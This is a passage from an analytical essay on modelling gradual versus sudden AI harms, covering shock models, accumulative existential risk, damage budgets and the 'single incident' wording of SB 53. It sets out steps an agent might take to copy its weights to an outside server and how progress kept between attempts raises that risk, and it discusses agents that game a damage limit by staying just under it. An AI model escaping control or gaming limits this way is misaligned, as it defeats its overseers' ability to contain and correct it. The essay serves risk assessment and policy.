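Reliability engineers have long studied such combinations, because machines can wear out, break suddenly, or break suddenly because they are worn. Their shock models describe a system that receives shocks of random size at random times. *Mixed shock models* (Gut, 2001) describes two traditional kinds. In an extreme shock model, a single large enough shock destroys the system. In a cumulative shock model, the system fails when the sum of the shocks exceeds a limit. Gut combines them in a model where the system fails in whichever way comes first. Gut's own basement in Uppsala flooded in both ways, first in August 1997 after about an hour of extremely heavy rain,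 and again a year later after a few days of fairly heavy rain.

The running example with a constant hazard resembles Gut's combined model. The waste passes its limit after about 1,200 steps, while the unrecoverable act takes 10,000 steps on average. Gut shows that, for high limits, the chance of the sudden failure coming first approaches 1 − e^(−r), where r is the time the waste takes to pass its limit divided by the average time to the sudden failure. Here r is 0.12, so if the agent keeps going until something fails, the waste would stop it in about 89% of cases.

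In Gut's model, small shocks do not make the system more vulnerable to a large one. Mercier and Pham (2014), in *A random shock model with mixed effect*, add that link. Every shock that the system survives increases its wear and also permanently raises its failure rate. They give the example of a cabin hanging from a cable, where each trip wears the cable and makes a sudden failure of the pulley more likely. If shock i comes at time Tᵢ and raises the failure rate by Vᵢ, the probability of surviving to time t includes the factor

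exp(−[V₁ · (t − T₁) + V₂ · (t − T₂) + …])

Each increase in the hazard lasts for all the remaining steps, so early damage is worse than late damage. In the running example with m = 10, every lost unit raises the hazard by 0.00001. A unit lost at step 100 adds 0.009 to the sum of the hazards, while a unit lost at step 900 adds 0.001.

Damage can also make further damage more likely. *Reliability Analysis of Systems Subject To Mutually Dependent Competing Failure Processes* (Yousefi and Coit, 2019) presents a model in which shocks add to wear, and wear makes shocks more frequent by the same kind of linear rule. If each unit lost in the running example raised the chance of a loss at every later step by 0.1 percentage points, the average loss over 1,000 steps would be 172 units instead of 100, and the chance of catastrophe would be 56%.

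Yousefi and Coit illustrate their model with a hydraulic valve and find that the valve becomes less reliable as the link from wear to shocks gets stronger. We can learn little about sudden failures from this result, though. With the numbers they chose, a fatal shock would have to be six standard deviations above the average, so practically all the simulated failures must come from wear.

A system can also become weaker while the shocks stay the same. Cirillo and Hüsler (2010), in *Generalized extreme shock models with a possibly increasing threshold*, describe an earlier model by Gut and Hüsler in which a large shock that the system survives, perhaps with a crack, reduces how large the next one must be to be fatal. Suppose the first large shock has a 10% chance of being fatal, and each one the system survives raises that chance by ten percentage points for the next. The chance of surviving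 five is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%, compared with 59% if the chance of a fatal shock had stayed at 10%.

Cirillo and Hüsler add shocks that strengthen the system, as when engineers run in a new turbine, but these can occur only before the first harmful shock. That restriction makes sense for metal but less so for organisations, which often start keeping a separate backup only after nearly losing their data.

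### Weakened resilience and a trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies a similar idea to society as a whole. An existential risk here is a risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The decisive hypothesis is that this risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that existential risks from AI result from smaller disruptions that build up and gradually weaken "systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

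Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is a mixed model, despite its name. The disruptions are the accumulated damage, the loss of resilience is the rise in hazard, and the collapse is an absorbing state. A weakened society can carry on for years if no trigger comes, and a resilient society can survive a trigger that would make a weakened one collapse. Under pure accumulation, society would collapse once the total damage passed a limit, even without a trigger.

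Other papers classify the same structure differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a systemic failure decisive if it has a clear triggering event, even if the vulnerability builds up beforehand, so Kasirzadeh's collapse would count as decisive. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, groups Kasirzadeh with Kulveit and colleagues, whose gradual disempowerment needs no trigger. A government could reduce the risk Kasirzadeh describes by protecting against triggers, but that would do little against gradual disempowerment.

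Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated disinformation has ruined public debate, surveillance has eroded trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have become a route for cyberattacks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

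The scenario shows how earlier damage could make each later stage worse. But it is a weak test of the hypothesis, because a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids would be a disaster even for a healthy society. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could cause a catastrophe once society is fragile, but the scenario doesn't illustrate this. A better example would begin with an event that societies have survived before, such as a regional blackout, and explain why it would now be fatal.

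Kasirzadeh also writes of disruptions crossing critical thresholds, but doesn't say where they lie. Whether the hazard rises gradually or jumps at a threshold affects how much warning people would get. In the running example, suppose the hazard is zero until the damage reaches 60 units, and 0.1% per step after that. With steady damage, the chance of catastrophe over 1,000 steps is 33%, and all of it falls in the last 400. A checker who counted only disasters and near misses would learn nothing in the first 600 steps. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that such a process is too complex to predict, and proposes monitoring for early signs of instability in response. This could work if people measure resilience directly, for example by testing how quickly hospitals can switch to emergency power, but not if they wait for failures.

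Another objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but not that their effects are permanent, since economies recovered. The claim that the collapse would be unrecoverable is the least supported part of the hypothesis.

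Sienicki and Sienicki give that claim a probability of its own. With p for the probability of a catastrophe and I for the probability that it leads to a permanent endpoint, such as extinction,

existential risk = p · I + Pr(permanent endpoint without a catastrophe)

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis concerns the first term, and the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could fall under the second. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against judging a policy by I alone. Suppose p and I are both 10%, so the first term is 1%. A policy that prevents mostly recoverable catastrophes might lower p to 3% and the first term to 0.8%. This would raise I to 27%, even though the world had become safer.

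### Harm reached through milestones

An agent can also reach a sudden harm through a series of smaller successes. To copy itself to an outside machine, it might have to find a password, rent a server, transfer its weights and start the copy. The harm happens at a definite moment, but progress towards it can accumulate over several attempts. The agent can carry on from where it failed unless the organisation changes its passwords and wipes the machine after every failure, which forces it to start again.

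In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how much this matters for an agent that must pass k milestones in order, with B attempts in total and a probability p of success on each attempt.

If every failure erases all progress, the agent needs k successes in a row. Any particular stretch of k attempts succeeds throughout with probability pᵏ, and there are B − k + 1 places where the stretch could begin. When success is rare, this gives

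chance of completion ≈ (B − k + 1) · pᵏ ≈ B · pᵏ

If the agent keeps its progress, it needs k successes anywhere among the B attempts. There are C(B, k) ways to choose which attempts succeed, or roughly Bᵏ/k! when B is large. As long as Bp is small,

chance of completion ≈ C(B, k) · pᵏ ≈ (Bp)ᵏ/k!

With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts therefore doubles the risk if failures erase progress, but multiplies it by 16 if they don't.

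Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to tests that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each tried each of a task's four milestones ten times, starting from a prepared state, and failed every time. If p were 8.8% at every milestone, a model would still fail all 40 times with probability 0.912⁴⁰, or 2.5%, so the tests cannot rule out a p that high at 97.5% confidence.

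With this value, p⁴ is about 0.00006. If failures erase progress, a successful stretch can begin at up to 166 places before the bound exceeds 1%, so the record of failures supports a 1% bound for 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that bound for only 10 attempts, because the chance of completion is about 0.8% after 10 and more than 1% after 11. (The 0.8% comes from an exact calculation. The rough formula would give 2.5%, because it requires Bp to be small and Bp is 0.88 here.) Both limits still hold if the chances differ between milestones.

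Keeping even part of its progress between attempts lets an agent avoid most of the effect of a reset. If it keeps what it has achieved once it passes the second of the four milestones, the general bound in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* covers only 20 attempts. Wiping the machine after a failure is therefore of limited use if one working password survives.

The tests cannot show which of these limits applies, because each started from a prepared state and nobody observed what a failure would have erased in real use. The calculation also assumes that success is no more likely in deployment than it was in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the tests do not check it. The assumption fails if the agent learns from its failures, or if it reaches a milestone with notes that were not in the testers' prepared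 state. An agent may also find a route that skips a milestone.

Attempts can also share a hidden cause. Suppose 10% of computers have a security flaw that makes every attempt succeed, and every attempt fails on the rest. A tester who uses a fresh computer each time will measure a 10% success rate at each milestone and calculate a 1% chance of passing two milestones in two attempts. The real chance is 10%, because an agent that passes the first milestone is on a flawed computer and will also pass the second. Most of these violations of the assumption raise the real risk above the calculated one, so an organisation that can't rule them out should not rely on the bound even for ten attempts.

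## What is lost when gradual harm becomes a bad state

A modeller who can build counter states might conclude that bad states are enough for every harm, sudden or gradual. The argument has three premises:

1. A counter can turn any finite damage limit into a bad state.
2. The organisation already has a measure of damage and a limit.
3. Only crossing the limit matters.

If all three are true, the organisation loses nothing by describing a gradual harm as a bad state, because the probability of reaching that state is the only number it needs.

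The claim about counters holds if the run has a horizon, the checker can see the losses, and the limit applies to each run rather than to an average over runs. The other two premises, that the harm has a measure and a limit, are also true for an organisation with 120 units in reserve and no income. Its accounts measure the losses, its reserve sets the limit, and the 121st loss bankrupts it, which none of the first 120 did. Most gradual harms do not have such a measure and limit.

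### Where the limit comes from

People usually set damage limits by judgement. Even in research on simulated robots, they choose the cost threshold by hand. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) list this as a weakness of constrained Markov decision processes in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, because choosing the threshold often takes a lot of tuning and prior knowledge of the environment.

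The choice of limit can decide whether an agent passes. In the running example, the chance of exceeding the limit is about 13% for a limit of 110, 1.7% for 120, and 0.1% for 130. An organisation that tolerates a breach in 2% of runs would accept the agent with a limit of 120 and reject it with a limit of 110, though the agent behaves the same way in both cases.

People can also disagree about the measure. Suppose an agent wastes $90,000 of server time and 500 hours of staff time, and the limit on total waste is $120,000. If an hour of staff time is worth $50, the total is $115,000, which is within the limit, but at $70 an hour it is $125,000, which is over. People can even disagree about whether human oversight has increased or decreased. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed more changes than before but a smaller share of them.

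The philosopher Warren Quinn described a related difficulty in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A person wears a device that delivers an electric current at settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week the wearer may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but may never turn it down. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so each increase seems worth accepting. But at the top setting, the wearer has $10 million and is in so much pain that they would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

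A manager who gets a weekly request to raise the damage limit by one unit is in much the same position. No single increase, such as from 120 to 121, is worth arguing over, so a manager who judges each request separately will approve them all.

One reply to Quinn is that the steps can't all be negligible. If the pain at setting 1,000 is worse than losing $10 million, then the average step adds pain that is worse than losing $10,000, so at least one step adds pain that outweighs the $10,000 it pays. The wearer can't find that step by comparing neighbouring settings. But Quinn allows the wearer to try out all the settings each week, and comparing setting 300 with setting 400 would show whether a million dollars makes up for the added pain.

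This reply works only if pain and money can be measured on the same scale. Waste poses no difficulty because the damage is already money, so the manager can ask what 50 more units would cost. Nobody has such a scale for the loss of oversight, so the puzzle remains in that case.

Quinn's answer was that the wearer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though the next setting will look just as good when the time comes. The manager should do the same, which justifies a somewhat arbitrary limit. But the argument that nothing is lost still fails. If the organisation could just as reasonably have chosen 115 or 125, nothing special happens at 120, so it can't be true that only crossing 120 matters. The two premises are plausible together only where the limit is a fact about the world, as with a fixed reserve.

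### Below the limit and beyond it

An agent that lost exactly 119 units in every run would never cross the limit, so its reach probability would be 0, compared with 1.7% for the policy in the running example. By that measure it would be the safer of the two, but it would do 19% more damage on average.

Training could easily produce such an agent. If carelessness saves time and the agent earns reward for speed, the best policy under a limit of 120 is to be careless until it has nearly reached the limit and careful afterwards.

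The specification also omits the amount of damage above the limit. Suppose two policies each cross the limit of 120 units in 1% of runs. In those runs, damage stops at 121 units under the first policy and reaches 10,000 under the second. Their reach probabilities are equal, but the damage above the limit, averaged over all runs, is 0.01 units for the first policy and 98.8 for the second.

The same gap affects what an agent does after a breach. Suppose a run has lost 121 units and has 500 steps left. The agent can halt and keep the loss at 121 units, or carry on with a faster method that wastes ten units per step and end at 5,121. The reach probability is 1 either way, because the run is already in Over, the absorbing state for all totals above the limit. An agent that earns any reward for speed will therefore carry on.

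This may not matter to a bankrupt organisation, which has nothing left to protect, but it would matter to the creditors, who bear any further loss.

### Rate, recovery, warning and who pays

A counter records the total damage but not when it happened. Two runs could each have lost 60 units by step 500. One lost them at a steady rate and is on course to finish near the limit. The other lost one unit at each of the last 60 steps because of a faulty loop, and will pass the limit in 61 more steps if nobody intervenes. Both runs have the same counter state unless the modeller added a variable for the loop.

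Over also does not reflect recovery. An agent that loses 125 units and then recovers 100 gets the same result as one that never tries to repair the damage, so training an agent to avoid Over gives it no reason to repair anything once it has entered that state.

A yes-or-no result is worst for early warning, because it changes very little until the damage is close to the limit. The table shows how the running example changes as the chance of a loss at each step rises.

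| Chance of a loss per step | Average total | Chance of passing 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80 | under 0.001% |
| 9% | 90 | 0.06% |
| 10% | 100 | 1.7% |
| 11% | 110 | 14% |
| 12% | 120 | 48% |

If a checker looks at 20 runs in each row and counts only breaches, they will almost certainly see none in the first two rows, and will see none in the third row seven times out of ten. If they instead average the totals of those runs, they can estimate each row's average to within about four units, and would notice the rise from 80 to 90. The waste grows for a long time before breaches become common.

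Finally, a single total leaves out who bears the harm. Suppose an agent in a benefits office causes 120 days of delay. It may have made 120 people wait one day each, or one person wait four months for money they live on. A counter for each person would show the difference but would make the model enormous. Adding a limit on the longest delay for any one person would enlarge the model far less.

### Totals across runs

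An agent that loses 119 units per run passes the test in all 10,000 runs and loses 1.19 million units in total. If all the runs draw on one reserve of 120 units, the organisation goes bankrupt during the second run.

A checker who looks at runs one at a time can't tell whether the average over runs is within a limit. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) explains why. It defines a property as a set of acceptable runs, which a system satisfies if each of its runs belongs to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs, so whether a system satisfies it depends on all the system's runs together. One of the paper's examples is a limit on a system's mean response time over all its runs.

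"The average loss is at most 100" is not a property of single runs. If it were, there would be a list of acceptable runs, and a system would meet the limit exactly when all its possible runs were on the list. A system whose only possible run loses 110 units breaks the limit, so that run can't be on the list. But a system with two equally likely runs, the same run and one that loses 80, has an average loss of 95 and meets the limit, so both runs must be on the list. This is a contradiction, so no such list exists.

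Whether a loss of 110 is acceptable depends on what happens in other runs, so the checker cannot judge the loss from one run's log, even if the run is short and the log is complete. Boker and colleagues describe a different obstacle for long-run averages, where no finite log can refute a claim about the average within one endless run.

A total is easier to handle than an average. A checker can join 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps into one run of ten million steps, carrying the loss counter over from each run to the next. The combined loss is then a property of that long run, so "more than a million units lost" can be a bad state.

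A limit on the reach probability isn't a property of single runs either, but it takes only one yes-or-no fact from each of them.

### Catastrophe as a "single incident" in law

Legislators have faced the same choice. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, gives the definition. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion of property loss or damage. The harm must be one "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model" that does one of the following:

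- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition is a threshold, so it puts an incident that seriously injures 51 people in the same category as one that kills a million. It also counts a death and a serious injury equally. The limits on people and property apply separately, so an incident that seriously injures exactly 50 people and destroys exactly $1 billion of property exceeds neither.

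Suppose an agent steals $60,000 from each of 20,000 small businesses over a year, $1.2 billion in all. No single theft comes near the limit, but the campaign passes it after ten months if all the thefts count as one incident. The act's definitions don't include "single incident", so a court might have to decide whether they do.

Slow damage can still count if it has a single source. If a model escapes its developer's control once and then causes losses for months, all those losses arguably arise from that escape. So the wording excludes harm from many separate incidents, which isn't quite the same as gradual harm.

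An earlier draft of the bill would have covered the thefts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that in July 2025 the bill referred to "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and set the limit at 100 people. The committee's analysis for a September hearing, which has the same title, shows that "scheme, or course of conduct" had been removed and the limit lowered to 50 people. Removing the phrase narrowed the definition for repeated harms, while lowering the limit widened it for sudden ones. The September analysis attributes a list of changes, including narrower definitions, to "opposition concerns", but it doesn't mention this phrase, so any explanation for its removal is a guess.

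The lost phrase matters less than it might seem, because the definition also requires the harm to come from one of the listed kinds of conduct. Either wording would exclude a company whose staff gradually stop checking an obedient agent, an agent that wastes money without stealing it, and the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The enacted law also requires fewer reports of self-exfiltration than the July draft did. The draft treated any unauthorised copying of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident", which developers must report. The enacted law counts such copying only if it results in death or bodily injury. A completed copy on a stranger's server, the best choice of bad state for self-exfiltration, therefore no longer requires a report by itself. Developers must still report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt,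 provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Other states have copied California's definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, has the same limits and "single incident" wording. It also excludes falls in share prices, which makes sense, since a 0.1% fall wipes a billion dollars off the value of a trillion-dollar company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's definition as virtually identical. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

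The European Union took a different approach. The AI Act's definition of "systemic risk", as quoted by Emergo by UL, a medical-device consultancy, covers risks from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. These risks must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", and must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The definition doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident or to reach a numerical threshold, so many small thefts could qualify, and perhaps a broad decline in human oversight could too.

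The EU definition leaves out gradual harms that stay inside one organisation, like the daily waste in the running example, and harms that don't depend on a model's high-impact capabilities. It is also much harder to apply, because a developer can't know in advance how much harm is "significant", and two regulators could reasonably disagree. The EU supplements the definition with a Code of Practice, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* describes as a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations.

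The EU's rules for incident reports also rely on definite events. According to the law firm BCLP's summary, a developer has two days to report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Two days may be too short to find out whether a disruption is irreversible, and the phrase doesn't specify who must be unable to reverse it, or by when.

### Why a legislator might start narrow

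A reporting deadline needs a starting point. California gives developers 15 days from the discovery of a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. With 20,000 small thefts, it is unclear when the deadline should start running. A single incident is also easier to trace to one developer's model, whereas several companies' models may contribute to a slow decline in oversight, along with staff cuts and bad management. Leaving a gradual harm out of these state laws doesn't make it legal, since each of the 20,000 thefts is still a crime.

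Legislators may also want to learn more before they regulate further. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. This is a good argument for starting with a narrow law on sudden harms, but it works less well for gradual ones, because developers have to report only the incidents that the act defines, and a slow harm may never produce one. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the definition of "catastrophic risk". Legislators can still change that definition, but the evidence for doing so will mostly have to come from outside the act's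 reports.

Once people have agreed on a number, they tend to reuse it. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a confidential Anthropic draft would allow models to be blocked only above the same limits of 50 people or $1 billion. Blocking a model is far more drastic than requiring its developer to publish an assessment, so one would expect a higher limit for blocking. If 50 people is the right limit for blocking, it is probably too high for reporting.

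### The case for a limit

Despite all this, a limit is often the best rule available. If an agent is instead told to keep waste as low as reasonably possible, no one can tell from a log showing 80 units of waste whether it complied. With a limit of 120, anyone can tell from the log, and a program can stop the agent at the limit without understanding the work.

A limit also lets people settle a disagreement before it becomes expensive. An insurer and a client may disagree about how bad a loss of 100 units is and still agree in January that the insurer pays for anything above 120. If they wait until the loss has happened, each has a reason to argue for a convenient figure. Quinn's wearer has the same problem alone, because the wearer is always about to receive another $10,000 when deciding whether to stop.

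It is therefore a weak objection to a limit that its number is arbitrary, since speed limits are arbitrary too. The objection is stronger when the number is treated as a complete account of the harm, and most of the repairs below keep the limit and add something to it.

### Repairs

Much of the missing information comes back if the organisation sets more than one limit. For whole-number losses, the average total is exactly the sum of the probabilities of exceeding each possible limit:

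E[D] = Pr(D > 0) + Pr(D > 1) + Pr(D > 2) + …

With a limit at every whole number, a checker could compute the full distribution of the total. In the running example, that takes a counter that goes up to 1,000, which makes 20 × 1,001 = 20,020 states, few enough for a laptop to handle. So the loss of information about the total comes from using only one bad state, rather than from using bad states at all.

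A few well-placed limits are usually enough. Suppose the organisation allows at most 20% of runs to exceed 110 units, 2% to exceed 120, and 0.01% to exceed 1,000. The policy in the running example meets all three limits. The agent that always loses 119 fails the limit at 110, and the policy that goes on to 10,000 fails the limit at 1,000. SB 53 has a loosely similar provision that lets developers use "multiple-tiered thresholds", but those tiers measure a model's capabilities, not the damage it has done.

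CVaR, the average damage over the worst runs, is another way to catch large overshoots. Over the worst 1% of runs, it is 121 for the policy that stops just past the limit and 10,000 for the other policy, so a cap of 150 separates them. The cap doesn't catch the agent that always loses 119, because its CVaR is also 119. To catch that agent, an organisation needs a limit on average damage or a lower threshold.

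A limit on the rate of loss gives an earlier warning. Suppose an alarm goes off if the agent loses more than 20 units in any block of 100 steps, with the count reset at the start of each block. In the running example, about 0.8% of normal runs would set it off. A faulty loop that loses one unit per step would set it off after at most 41 steps, while a limit of 120 on the total could let the loop run for 121. The rate limit can't replace the limit on the total, because an agent that stays just within the rate limit could still lose 200 units in a run.

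When damage adds up across runs, the organisation can pool the budget. Over 10,000 runs, the policy in the running example loses about a million units, give or take 2,000. That policy would almost never exhaust a pooled budget of 1,005,000, but an agent that loses 119 every time would use it up after 8,445 runs. The margin can be this small because good and bad luck largely cancel out over so many runs. Pooling can be unfair, because one department can use up a budget that others were counting on, so a limit per run is still useful. Pooling also requires someone who can see all the runs, and separate companies that use the same model may not want to share their logs.

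If the organisation cares about several kinds of damage, it can give each one its own budget. The method by Brahmanage and Kumar, which carries a repaired budget in the state, extends to several budgets. It also works for any size of budget without retraining, so if the limit is a matter of judgement, the organisation could see how much useful work the agent does with 110, 120 or 130 units before choosing.

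None of these limits guides an agent that has already broken them. Under the method by Yu, Ma and colleagues, an agent that can no longer avoid a violation tries to make its worst future violation as small as possible. Ganai and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that such an agent may commit any number of smaller violations. If its worst violation will be ten units whatever it does, it can also commit a nine-unit violation at each of the next 100 steps, 900 units in all, without worsening its score. The agent may also fail to return to safety when it could.

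Their alternative adds up the damage instead. Let φ(s) be the probability of a violation from state s under the safest policy, V(s) the expected reward, and C(s) the expected discounted damage. The agent maximises the average over starting states of

V(s) · (1 − φ(s)) − C(s) · φ(s)

with the extra condition that C(s) must be zero wherever the safest policy avoids every violation. If nothing is random, φ is either 0 or 1. Where it is 0, the agent pursues reward without any violation, and where it is 1, it ignores reward and does as little further damage as it can. When outcomes are random, φ can lie in between, and the agent weighs both goals. For the case without randomness, Ganai and colleagues prove that the agent returns to safety whenever some policy can, with the least total damage on the way, provided that the horizon is infinite and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

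They designed this for rules that allow no violation. Brahmanage and Kumar's later method handles budgets for accumulated damage, but leaves the agent with no permitted action if every action is expected to cause more damage than the remaining budget allows. This can happen because the agent's estimates of future damage may be wrong.

The two ideas can be combined. The agent chooses among the actions that fit within its remaining budget, and if none do, it takes the one with the least expected further damage. In the earlier example, the agent that has lost 121 units would then halt instead of going on to 5,121. This requires the model to keep counting above the limit, so the modeller can no longer merge all the higher totals into Over.
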